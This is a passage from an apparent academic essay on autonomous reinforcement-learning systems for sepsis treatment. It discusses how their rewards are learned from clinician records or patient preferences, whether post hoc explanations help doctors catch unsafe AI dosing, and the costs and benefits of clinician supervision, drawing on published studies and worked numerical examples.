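Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied inverse RL to the records of 14,012 patients from the Boston database. They used a decision-tree method to find the measurements most closely linked to death, which were blood oxygen pressure and clotting time. Their program then adjusted the weights on changes in these measurements and in standard signs of sepsis, such as organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate. They reported that the learned policy could greatly reduce mortality, but this was another estimate from past records.

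Every ingredient of that reward was a physiological measurement or a score based on such measurements. Inverse RL can change the weights of the ingredients that developers supply, but it can't add one they left out. Even if the doctors in Boston had often limited treatment to spare patients a life with severe disability, this program could only have fitted their decisions to blood pressure, clotting and other physiological measures.

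Doctors' decisions may also reflect interests other than the patient's. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases in which clinicians override an AI's recommendation, but warns that not all overrides carry the same information. A novice nurse practitioner may reject a drug because it is unfamiliar, while an experienced doctor may reject it because the patient's potassium is too high. Decisions can also depend on how clinicians are paid. Those paid for each service may prefer to refer a patient to a cardiologist, while those paid for good results at low cost may override the same referral. A program that inferred its goal from such decisions could learn the clinicians' financial incentives.

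### Learning from stated preferences

*Preference learning* asks which of two outcomes or courses of treatment is better and builds a reward from the answers. It doesn't require the treatment in either case to have been optimal. A common formula gives the probability that someone prefers course i to course j:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards for the two courses. If they are equal, the predicted probability that course i is preferred is 50%. If Rᵢ is 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. The program adjusts the rewards until its predictions fit the stated preferences.

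Collecting such preferences is expensive, so Tan and colleagues used hospital discharge summaries instead. They had a language model use the summaries to score 25,370 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs of stays with different scores then served as preferences. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and to summaries with more information about sepsis and its treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries to check the model's reliability.

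The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on simpler rewards, with similar mortality. These results are retrospective and have the weaknesses of all such estimates. But the method addresses one fault of the AI Clinician's reward, which is that it treats all survivors alike.

It does not show what patients wanted. The summaries are clinicians' accounts, and the researchers defined the scale:

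1. Death after rapid or potentially preventable deterioration
2. Death after a prolonged or largely irreversible illness
3. Survival with severe unresolved complications
4. Survival with partial recovery
5. Survival with good recovery

On this scale, any survival is better than any death, even when the survivor is close to dying. The scale can't represent the preference of a patient who would rather die than live with certain disabilities. It also ranks a prolonged death above a rapid one. That may make sense as a judgment of how well treatment worked, but some patients would prefer the rapid death.

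Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, take preferences from the patients themselves. Before each stage of treatment, the patient fills in a questionnaire, for example by rating how important certain activities are to her. From the answers, the method estimates a hidden preference H and combines two outcomes:

U = Φ(H) × F + [1 − Φ(H)] × S

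F is the treatment's efficacy and S is its toxicity score, with higher numbers better for both. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts H to a weight between 0 and 1. Efficacy and toxicity count equally when H is 0, but when H is 1, efficacy has a weight of 0.84 and toxicity 0.16.

Suppose a strong drug scores 80 for efficacy and 40 for toxicity, and a mild one scores 60 and 70. The mild drug has the higher overall score for a patient with an H of 0, by 65 to 60, but the strong drug has the higher score for a patient with an H of 1, by about 74 to 62.

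The method works backwards from the last stage of treatment and allows preferences to change between stages. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who lives in a city. He might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, to avoid a drug that dulls his thinking. After moving to the suburbs, he might need to drive and so accept the drug to lower his risk of seizures.

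This is much closer to what McDougall asked for, but Zhong and Wang have tested it only in simulations. It still assumes that the records contain every confounder. Developers also choose the two outcomes, so a patient who cares most about something else, such as staying at home, can't express that through the formula. A patient in septic shock may also be unable to fill in a questionnaire.

Zhao makes the general point that even when a reward is learned from preferences or language, someone still has to make the ethical choice of whose preferences count and what to do when they conflict. He recommends that developers be able to trace each part of the reward to a statement by a particular person or group.

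### Offering more than one good treatment

Another approach is to keep the goals separate. Eckardt and colleagues describe *multi-objective RL*, which can handle conflicting aims, such as shrinking a tumour and limiting the side effects of chemotherapy. It looks for *Pareto optimal* policies, where no other policy is better on one goal without being worse on another.

In the earlier example, A and B are both Pareto optimal, because A has better survival and B has less disability. A third treatment with 72% survival and 15% severe disability would not be, since B is better on both counts. The program could discard this third treatment without any information about the patient's values, but it would need that information to choose between A and B.

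Keeping the goals separate can also preserve reasonable choices that a weighted sum would never rank first. Suppose treatment E gives 77% survival and leaves 21% of all patients severely disabled. Its reward, 0.77 − 0.21w, exceeds the reward for A only when w is above 0.33 and the reward for B only when w is below 0.27, so no value of w makes E the best of the three. But a patient might refuse any treatment with more than a 25% risk of severe disability and want the best chance of survival among the rest. She should choose E, and the reward formula can't represent her preference, whatever the value of w.

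When treatment involves many steps, the patient needs to choose a policy, not just the next dose, because the estimated value of today's dose depends on how the program will choose later ones. If a patient rejects one dose to protect her quality of life, but the program picks the later ones to maximise survival, she may get a combination that serves neither goal well.

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) keep a single reward, but their program recommends a set of actions with similar long-term results. A doctor or patient then chooses from the set, using knowledge the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's preferences. The team proved certain optimality guarantees for their algorithm and tested it in simulations and on a real clinical task, where it found meaningful alternatives.

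If the reward is survival, whoever defines "similar" decides how much survival a patient may give up for other goals. When the set includes every treatment within 5% of the best, the cutoff in the example is 76%, so the patient would never hear about B. At 10%, the cutoff falls to 72% and B is included.

Such a set is most useful when the options differ little in survival but a great deal in side effects. Someone must also choose from it, and a level 4 program could do so only by following instructions the patient had given earlier.

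### Doctors can misjudge patients too

A defender of autonomous RL can object that premise 3 compares the program with an ideal doctor. In practice, doctors don't always know what their patients want. McDougall herself cites a review by Couët and colleagues, which found that few healthcare providers consistently try to involve patients in decisions and "even fewer adjust care to patient preferences". Zhong and Wang also say that doctors have struggled with shared decision-making, partly because preferences are hard to measure.

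Comparisons between Watson and local doctors suggest that the treatment doctors recommend can depend on where patients are treated, not only on what they want. Di Nucci and colleagues cite a study in Thailand in which doctors' recommendations were among Watson's green or amber options in 83% of cases. Some disagreement arose because the Thai oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States. In some South Korean studies, agreement was only about 40%. This evidence is indirect because the studies did not measure whether the doctors or Watson came closer to what patients wanted.

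The objection is therefore serious. A doctor who never asks what matters to a patient may do no better than a program with a fixed reward, and a program that used a good questionnaire might do better than both. But Couët and colleagues' finding is about how often doctors involve patients, not how accurately doctors judge their preferences. A fair test would compare how well decisions match patients' values under ordinary care and under the program.

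A program with a fixed reward applies the same standard to every patient in every hospital that uses it, so it repeats the same mistakes, whereas doctors misjudge patients in various ways. A patient can also correct her doctor by speaking up, but she has no way to correct the program.

This suggests that premise 3 requires the patient to have a say but does not by itself require a clinician. Whether she also needs one depends partly on the clinician's role. *What is clinical medicine what should it be* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses two models of the doctor's role proposed by Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel. In one, the doctor helps the patient choose treatments that fit the values she already has. In the other, the *deliberative* model, doctor and patient work out together which health-related values are best to pursue in her situation.

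A questionnaire and a value-flexible program could do much of what the first model requires. The deliberative model is harder to automate, because the patient may not have settled on a value of w. Someone who has never been severely disabled might put w at 0.8, then lower it after talking to people who live with such a disability. A doctor can arrange that conversation and question a hasty answer, though a nurse or counsellor might do so just as well.

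If the patient is unconscious, as many patients with septic shock are, her wishes may have to come from her relatives or a written advance directive. Some ethicists have discussed software that would predict her wishes from other information about her, but the program would still be acting on an estimate of w that she had never confirmed.

None of these arrangements requires a clinician to approve each dose. A patient could discuss her goals with a doctor before treatment, choose a policy that reflects them, and ask for a change if she later felt differently. Premise 3 is a strong objection to a program whose developers set one goal for everyone, but a weaker objection to a program that acts alone to pursue a goal the patient chose.

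## What explanations are needed for, and whether they work

A program can give a patient the wrong dose even when it pursues a goal she chose. Premise 4 of the case against full autonomy is that nobody can check, consent to or take responsibility for a dose that has no explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether checking, consent and responsibility require an explanation. Premise 4 favours supervised systems only if doctors make better decisions when they receive an explanation, and researchers have tested whether they do.

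### Four uses of an explanation

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it should help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Expose errors | The doctor at the bedside | Notice a bad dose before the patient receives it |
| Support consent | The patient or her relatives | Decide whether to accept the treatment |
| Allow someone to answer for the decision | The doctor, the hospital or an investigator | Judge whether giving the dose was reasonable |
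| Repair the system | The developers | Find a fault and correct it |

A doctor at the bedside has little time to examine a recommendation, while a developer can spend weeks examining thousands. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive-care doctors took about 80 seconds to read a case and choose two doses, with or without an explanation. By counting past cases, for example, a developer could discover that there was almost no evidence for the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended for the sickest patients, but a doctor with one patient probably couldn't. Retzlaff and colleagues count finding and fixing bugs among the benefits of explanation.

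Researchers can also find errors without any explanation. Festor and colleagues found the AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations by comparing its doses with patients' blood pressure and fluid levels. Similarly, a patient may not need to know how a program calculated her dose if she knows what the program is designed to achieve, how researchers tested it and what the alternatives are.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

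Researchers call a model *interpretable* if it is simple enough for a person to follow. A doctor can add up a risk score on paper, for example, and see exactly how each measurement affected the total. Nobody can follow a neural network with millions of numerical weights in this way, so developers use a second method to describe what it does. This description is called a *post hoc* explanation, and it can be wrong. Its *fidelity* is how accurately it describes the model.

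*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic and colleagues, reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration used models that people cannot interpret. Any explanations required for such devices would have to be post hoc, and Babic and colleagues warn against relying on those.

The AI Clinician falls somewhere between the two. Anyone can look up its recommended dose in a table, but the patient states listed there are clusters of similar measurements with no clinical names, so the table doesn't give a doctor the reason for the dose.

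### Why a dose is harder to explain than a diagnosis

The AI Clinician values a dose by the states it may lead to. Its only reward comes at the end, so before then the calculation is:

Q(s, a) = γ × [P(s₁) × V(s₁) + P(s₂) × V(s₂) + …]

P(s₁) and V(s₁) are the transition probability and the value of s₁, one of the possible next states.

Imagine a patient with low blood pressure who could receive more vasopressor or more fluid. Either treatment gives her an 80% chance of being stable in four hours and a 20% chance of being worse, which is worth 10 points. Being stable on more vasopressor is worth 60 points, and being stable with extra fluid is worth 57. Ignoring discounting, the two treatments have these values:

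More vasopressor: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50

More fluid: 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 10 = 47.6

The program chooses vasopressor only because 60 is higher than 57. Her blood pressure over the next four hours can't explain the choice, because both treatments are equally likely to stabilise her. Both numbers depend on later doses, and the 60 might be based on the program lowering the vasopressor as soon as she improves. If doctors took over and lowered it more slowly, being stable on vasopressor might be worth only 55. More vasopressor would then be worth 46, and fluid would be the better choice now.

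A complete explanation for a dose would have to cover every course the illness could take afterward. If each treatment could leave the patient in only one of three conditions, 18 decisions would allow about 387 million courses. A program that labels a retinal photograph doesn't have this problem, because the correct label doesn't depend on what anyone does next.

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients in a newer version of the Boston database. They note that explanation methods designed for RL generally need either a program trained from the start to have a readable policy or an accurate model of how patients would respond to other treatments. Instead, they used standard methods to explain why the program had put a patient in a particular state.

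They also noticed that the program often gave several treatments similar values. In the example above, the gap of 2.4 points corresponds to a survival difference of only 1.2 percentage points. An honest explanation might therefore be that the program gave the vasopressor a slightly higher value, but that its estimates may not be accurate enough to justify ranking it first.

### Four explanations of one decision

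One case in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The program recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. Her own doctors had given more fluid and left the vasopressor unchanged, and most of the senior doctors who assessed her without AI chose the same. A doctor would want to know why the program's recommendation differed. The measurements in the explanations below are invented.

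A *decision tree* would explain the recommendation as a series of yes-or-no questions. Is the woman's mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg? Has she already received more than two litres of fluid? If both answers are yes, the recommendation is to raise the vasopressor dose. The doctor can check each answer and may notice that none of the questions are about the woman's heart.

The explanation is exact if the tree is the policy, but it may be wrong if developers built the tree afterwards to imitate a more complicated policy. A tree that had a 90% chance of matching the policy on each decision, independently, would have only a 15% chance of matching it on all 18 decisions over three days. Even an exact tree states the rule without justifying it. The two-litre threshold would come from past records and could reflect confounding.

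A *feature attribution* divides the credit for a program's output among the measurements. Sivaraman and colleagues used a method based on Shapley values, which average a measurement's contribution over every order in which the measurements could be added. Suppose that without any measurements, a program gives a 10% probability that the woman belongs to a certain state. Her blood pressure alone would raise this to 40%, her lactate alone to 20%, and both together to 70%. Blood pressure adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 40 points. Lactate's credit, calculated the same way, is 20 points.

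The doctor would learn that blood pressure was the main reason the program grouped the woman with certain past patients, but not why those patients should receive a vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues found that their combination of methods gave simpler and more clinically sensible explanations than the others they tried. That is an understandable reason to choose it, but an explanation can make clinical sense without accurately describing the program's reasons, and if those reasons were bad, an accurate explanation should look strange.

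A *counterfactual* explanation identifies a change that would have altered the recommendation. For example, if the woman's mean arterial pressure had been 68 instead of 58, the program would have recommended no change to the vasopressor. This is useful if the doctor suspects that the pressure reading is wrong. Retzlaff and colleagues consider counterfactuals a direct way to see how inputs affect outputs, but each one explains little of a complex model, so people may need several.

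The doctor may be more interested in what would happen if the woman received fluid instead. The program could give her chance of survival as 75% with vasopressor and 74% with fluid. These are the same estimates that led to the recommendation, so they add no evidence for it, and if they are confounded, the explanation is too.

Finally, the program could show the past cases that most influenced its estimate, such as three patients with similar readings who survived after receiving more vasopressor. The doctor might notice that all three were under 50. But she can learn little about the drug's effect from three survivors unless she also sees the similar patients who died after receiving it and those who received fluid.

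### Whether explanations change prescriptions

Nagendran and colleagues tested explanations of the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors, 31 of them consultants. Each doctor read 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and set a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The cases came with no extra information, the doses that doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses plus an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescriptions.

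| Information shown | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the AI recommendations, with or without an explanation, had a statistically significant effect. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. The explanation was a simple feature attribution listing the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of her state. Several doctors commented that these measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma: AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't recognise, but doctors may not find an explanation based on such patterns convincing.

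The experiment measured how much the program influenced doctors, not whether the doses were right. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, and these effects could cancel out in an average. The result shows that this explanation did not make the program more persuasive, but not whether it improved any decisions. The recommendation alone may also have already persuaded every doctor who was open to it.

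On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.2 on average and senior doctors at 2.0, but these ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital therefore couldn't find out whether explanations influence its doctors just by asking them.

Sivaraman and colleagues got a similar result with 24 intensive-care clinicians, who thought aloud while treating four patients. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, and a written recommendation with a feature attribution for the third. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had given each one. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it came with the attribution or the chart, and they felt more confident in their decisions, but they were no more likely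 to choose what it recommended.

The clinicians all saw the displays in the same order, so some of the increase in their confidence may have come from getting used to the program. The researchers also deliberately picked cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice, so the clinicians may have been harder to persuade than usual.

When thinking aloud, some clinicians treated a recommendation as a basis for negotiation, accepting one part and rejecting or postponing another. A count of agreements would not show this. For the 76-year-old woman, a doctor might raise the vasopressor dose as advised but also give more fluid, so the explanation would apply to a treatment she didn't receive.

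### Whether explanations expose errors

Explanations could protect patients if doctors who receive unsafe advice read the reasons for it, notice that they are bad, and reject the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this sequence in a physical simulation of intensive care, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

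Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses before seeing a recommendation. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The researchers invented them all, but based the four accompanying explanations on methods they had used for RL systems:

- how much better the program rated the recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
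- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential past cases

The doctor could then confirm or change the doses.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by 0.30 µg/kg/min when its advice was unsafe and by 0.04 when it was safe. They probably recognised many of the bad doses because the doses were extreme, not because of the explanations.

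This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The study was too small to detect a moderate difference in attention. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who read them carefully would have found few clues to the error. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.4 for the past cases.

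A larger American experiment, published in JAMA in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, used explanations that did contain a clue. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each judged whether the patients in nine cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

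University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of several models that researchers had deliberately biased. It predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray, and this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

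| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. In 1,000 judgments, the biased model would turn about 113 correct answers into wrong ones. The heatmaps would prevent only 22 of these errors, and that benefit may be due to chance. The errors were mostly false positives, in which clinicians diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

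If the estimates are accurate, AI would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased, or more than about a third if it also gave explanations. Explanations would therefore slightly improve a mostly reliable system without making an unreliable one safe.

Jabbour and colleagues ran an online survey about diagnosis, and most participants would not have been experts in reading heatmaps. Still, it is better evidence about error detection than the eye-tracking study because it was much larger and used explanations that visibly pointed to the wrong part of the body. If many clinicians overlook such errors, they are unlikely to do better with an RL system, whose explanations concern future doses, which cannot be seen on an X-ray.

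Later work on medical images reports similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. With a heatmap added, accuracy was 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two other kinds of explanation and said they understood them better. But these participants were not medical experts, and understanding, trust and satisfaction are not the same as catching errors.

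*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a more favourable result, but its AI gave only correct advice, so anything that made participants trust the AI more would also have made them more accurate. A useful test has to include bad advice and bad explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did part of this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons given for an insulin dose without warning the doctors who saw them.

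### The argument that testing matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that whether a system works should matter more in medicine than whether anyone can explain it. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) summarises his reasoning. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so doctors often can't say how or why a treatment works, and this need not make their practice worse or deprive patients of anything they are owed. The usual example is lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to stabilise mood although nobody fully understands how it works.

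London also denies that doctors' own decisions are much easier to explain. According to *Diffused responsibility* (2022), he sees them as a mixture of experience, association and knowledge of causes, and warns that explanations can mislead. The history of breast cancer surgery supports this warning. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This explanation was clear and plausible, but a series of clinical trials refuted it.

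Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to fulfil people's hopes that explanations will earn health workers' trust, make AI decisions transparent and reduce bias. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment supports their argument about bias. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in a program whose advice nobody had shown to be right, which suggests a related danger.

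Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit such criticisms and defend the field. One fair defence is that the experiments tested particular explanations, some of them crude. Nagendran and colleagues themselves place a list of important measurements at the lower end of what counts as an explanation. A readable decision tree might do better than a heatmap, but that would need its own trial.

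London and Ghassemi and colleagues can both be right, but their arguments have different consequences for autonomous RL. If patients are owed an explanation that current methods can't supply, hospitals shouldn't use a program, however well it performs. If patients aren't owed one, as London argues, the failure of current methods is no objection to a program that has passed its tests. Premise 4 therefore depends more on whether patients are owed an explanation than on how good the explanations are.

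### Explanation as a condition of consent

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors owe patients reasons. Even if an unexplained AI is reliable, he thinks a doctor who can't explain a decision to the patient gives less effective and less respectful care. He allows exceptions for patients in desperate situations and for AI that works like a spellchecker, where the doctor can independently confirm the result.

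This view is hard to apply to sepsis. A patient in septic shock is in dire straits, so Chan's first exception might allow doctors to use an unexplained program for one of the most dangerous decisions in the hospital. His second exception would not apply, because doctors have no independent way to confirm the best dose. The first exception is easiest to defend when other treatments have failed and the patient has little to lose, which is not true of most patients with sepsis.

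A common reply is that human judgment is also a black box. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) points out that people easily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but adds that a patient can discuss a decision with the person who made it and ask about the part that matters to her. If she is afraid of losing her fingers, a doctor can talk about that risk, whereas a list of five important measurements stays the same whatever she asks.

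Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. The sepsis example makes this plausible. Before consenting, the 76-year-old woman or her family would want to know that a program was choosing the doses, that it was optimized only for survival, that it had not been tested in a trial, and that her doctors would have given more fluid. A feature attribution includes none of this, and a doctor could explain all of it without understanding the program's calculations. Consent therefore requires information about the program and its evidence more than an explanation of each dose.

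Explanations matter more when a patient is refused treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) examines disputes over whether to continue treatment that doctors think can no longer help. These often arise because families can't tell what doctors expect, or whether they want to stop because treatment would fail or because resources are short. A program that doesn't explain its predictions could make this worse, though the paper also considers whether greater accuracy might compensate. *“Just” accuracy?* also argues that fair procedures for allocating scarce medical resources require explanations. HealthExec quotes Babic and colleagues as recommending readable models from the outset where procedural fairness matters, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

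This argument is weaker against a sepsis program that only sets doses, because such a program doesn't decide who gets the last bed. The argument would apply if the program could withdraw treatment, and a policy that recommends very little treatment for the sickest patients comes close to doing that.

Someone who must account for a dose afterwards needs a different kind of explanation. Because the AI Clinician is locked, an investigator with the patient's measurements and the policy table could reconstruct which state the program assigned to the patient and what it recommended. That would show whether the software had malfunctioned. Whether the hospital was right to rely on the program would depend on how well it had been tested, though the law may also require further transparency. *Diffused responsibility* makes a similar point about AI that helps plan cancer treatment. If London is right,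 it may not matter to clinicians or patients how the system reaches its conclusions, provided that it is accurate and takes sufficient account of the medical facts.

### Accuracy that nobody has tested

London's argument requires good evidence that a treatment works, and the AI Clinician has not met that condition. Doctors can prescribe lithium without knowing how it works because they have such evidence. The evidence for the AI Clinician consists of estimates from past records. Sivaraman and colleagues' rebuilt version had an estimated value of 83.8 on the scale from −100 to +100, within the range the original developers had reported. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the estimate, but they used the same evaluation method, so any bias in the method would affect both estimates.

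The argument therefore doesn't support using the AI Clinician now, even under supervision. Above all, the system needs empirical validation, which explanations can't replace. A doctor may be reassured to learn that a dose depends on blood pressure and lactate, but she still doesn't know whether patients who receive it do better. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment seem to have considered such evidence only moderately important for their use of an AI system, rating randomised trials 3.3 out of 5 on average and observational studies 3.0.

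A successful trial would make the argument much stronger, but a policy would still not be quite like a drug. Lithium is the same substance in every patient, whereas the AI Clinician recommends different doses in 750 patient states, and a good average result can hide a bad recommendation in one of them. In a trial of 2,900 patients, half would receive the program's treatment. If 1% of those were in a state where its advice raised mortality from 40% to 60%, about 15 patients would be affected and three more would die, which the trial would almost certainly not detect.

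An explanation could help here if developers had it before the program treated anyone. With a readable policy, they could find every state in which the program withheld vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, then ask specialists whether the advice made sense and check how many past cases supported it. Unlike a doctor with 80 seconds, they would have time to study each state.

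## How well clinicians supervise the system

Premise 5 of the case against full autonomy is that a clinician supplies what the program lacks. To do this, the clinician has to notice and stop unsafe recommendations without rejecting so many good ones that the program becomes useless.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors manage this in sepsis, using the same simulation that produced the eye-tracking results. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients, and 19 of the doctors had usable eye-tracking data.

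After the doctors had seen the AI's recommendation and chosen their own doses, the researchers asked them whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. In this scenario, the doctor's role was similar to level 2 on the autonomy scale, where the program's decisions take effect unless an expert intervenes.

The researchers had invented the four safe and two unsafe recommendations that each doctor saw, so the experiment tested the doctors as supervisors rather than an RL program. An unsafe recommendation might be to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

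| Doctor's response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a second opinion | 57% | 36% |

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for how often doctors rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes cases in which a doctor would not have stopped the dose but asked for senior help, on the assumption that a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. Without that assumption, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead.

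Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the more experienced doctors. If those requests count as catching the error, the two groups did about equally well (94% and 91%). The less experienced doctors' safety record therefore depends on having a senior doctor available, and there may not be one at night.

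In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position might have prevented this.

Doctors on a real ward could do worse than 83%. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. The doctors were under no time pressure and made only one decision per patient. They had also decided on a dose before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. And a third of the recommendations were unsafe, whereas a doctor who sees one unsafe dose a month may stop looking for them. But a real patient gives a doctor more information than a mannequin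 does, and some of it might reveal a bad dose.

### The "mysterious oracle" dilemma

Even an alert doctor may be unable to tell the program's good advice from its bad advice. An RL program for sepsis is supposed to improve on current treatment, so its best advice will sometimes differ from what the doctor would have done, but harmful advice will differ too. Festor and colleagues use the term "mysterious oracle dilemma" for this situation, in which the program's advice may lead to better results on average but occasionally be bad, and the doctor may get no explanation to help her judge it.

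Suppose that, of 100 recommended doses, 80 match what the doctor would have chosen, 15 look wrong to her but are better, and 5 look wrong and are harmful. If she rejects every dose that looks wrong, she avoids the 5 harmful ones but loses the 15 improvements, and her patients get the same treatment they would have had without the program. If she accepts every dose, they get the 15 improvements and the 5 harmful doses. To do better than either, she has to distinguish the improvements from the harmful doses, but her own view of the right dose can't help because it disagrees with both.

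Festor and colleagues say clinicians will need to think critically about how reasonable each recommendation is. Clinicians should be able to catch a massive overdose this way, but it will help less when a dose falls within the range over which competent doctors disagree. That range is wide. In the simulation, doctors given the same information about the same patient chose very different initial doses.

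The dilemma also makes the 29% figure hard to interpret. When doctors stopped safe advice, they may have protected the patient from a mediocre dose or kept her from getting a better one. The experiment couldn't show which, because nobody knows the best dose.

### What supervision gains and loses

A hypothetical program makes 100 recommendations, 2 of them unsafe. Its supervisors stop 60% of the unsafe ones but also reject 10% of the safe ones. On average, they stop 1.2 unsafe recommendations, let 0.8 through, and reject 9.8 safe ones.

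Whether the patients are better off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Supervision improves results if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × r × L

Here p is the proportion of recommendations that are unsafe, s is the proportion of unsafe recommendations that supervisors stop, and r is the proportion of safe ones that they reject. H is how much more harm an unsafe dose would do than the dose the doctor gives instead. L is what the patient loses when the doctor replaces a safe recommendation with her own choice. In this example, H has to be more than about eight times as large as L (9.8 / 1.2).

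If an unsafe dose raises a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points and replacing a safe dose raises it by 1 point, clinicians who supervise 10,000 recommendations prevent 12 deaths and cause about 10. If replacing a safe dose raises the risk by 2 points, they still prevent 12 deaths but cause about 20.

The table shows how the result changes with other numbers, including the rates at which doctors stopped advice in the simulation.

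| Unsafe per 100 | Unsafe stopped | Safe rejected | Unsafe caught per 100 | Safe lost per 100 | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 1.2 | 9.8 | 8 × L |
| 2 | 83% | 29% | 1.7 | 28.4 | 17 × L |
| 33 | 83% | 29% | 27.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 × L |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% | 0.12 | 10.0 | 83 × L |

The doctors in the simulation caught more unsafe advice than the supervisors in the first example, but they also rejected a lot of safe advice, so their supervision would be harder to justify if only 2% of advice were unsafe. The last row shows that supervision also becomes harder to justify as the program improves.

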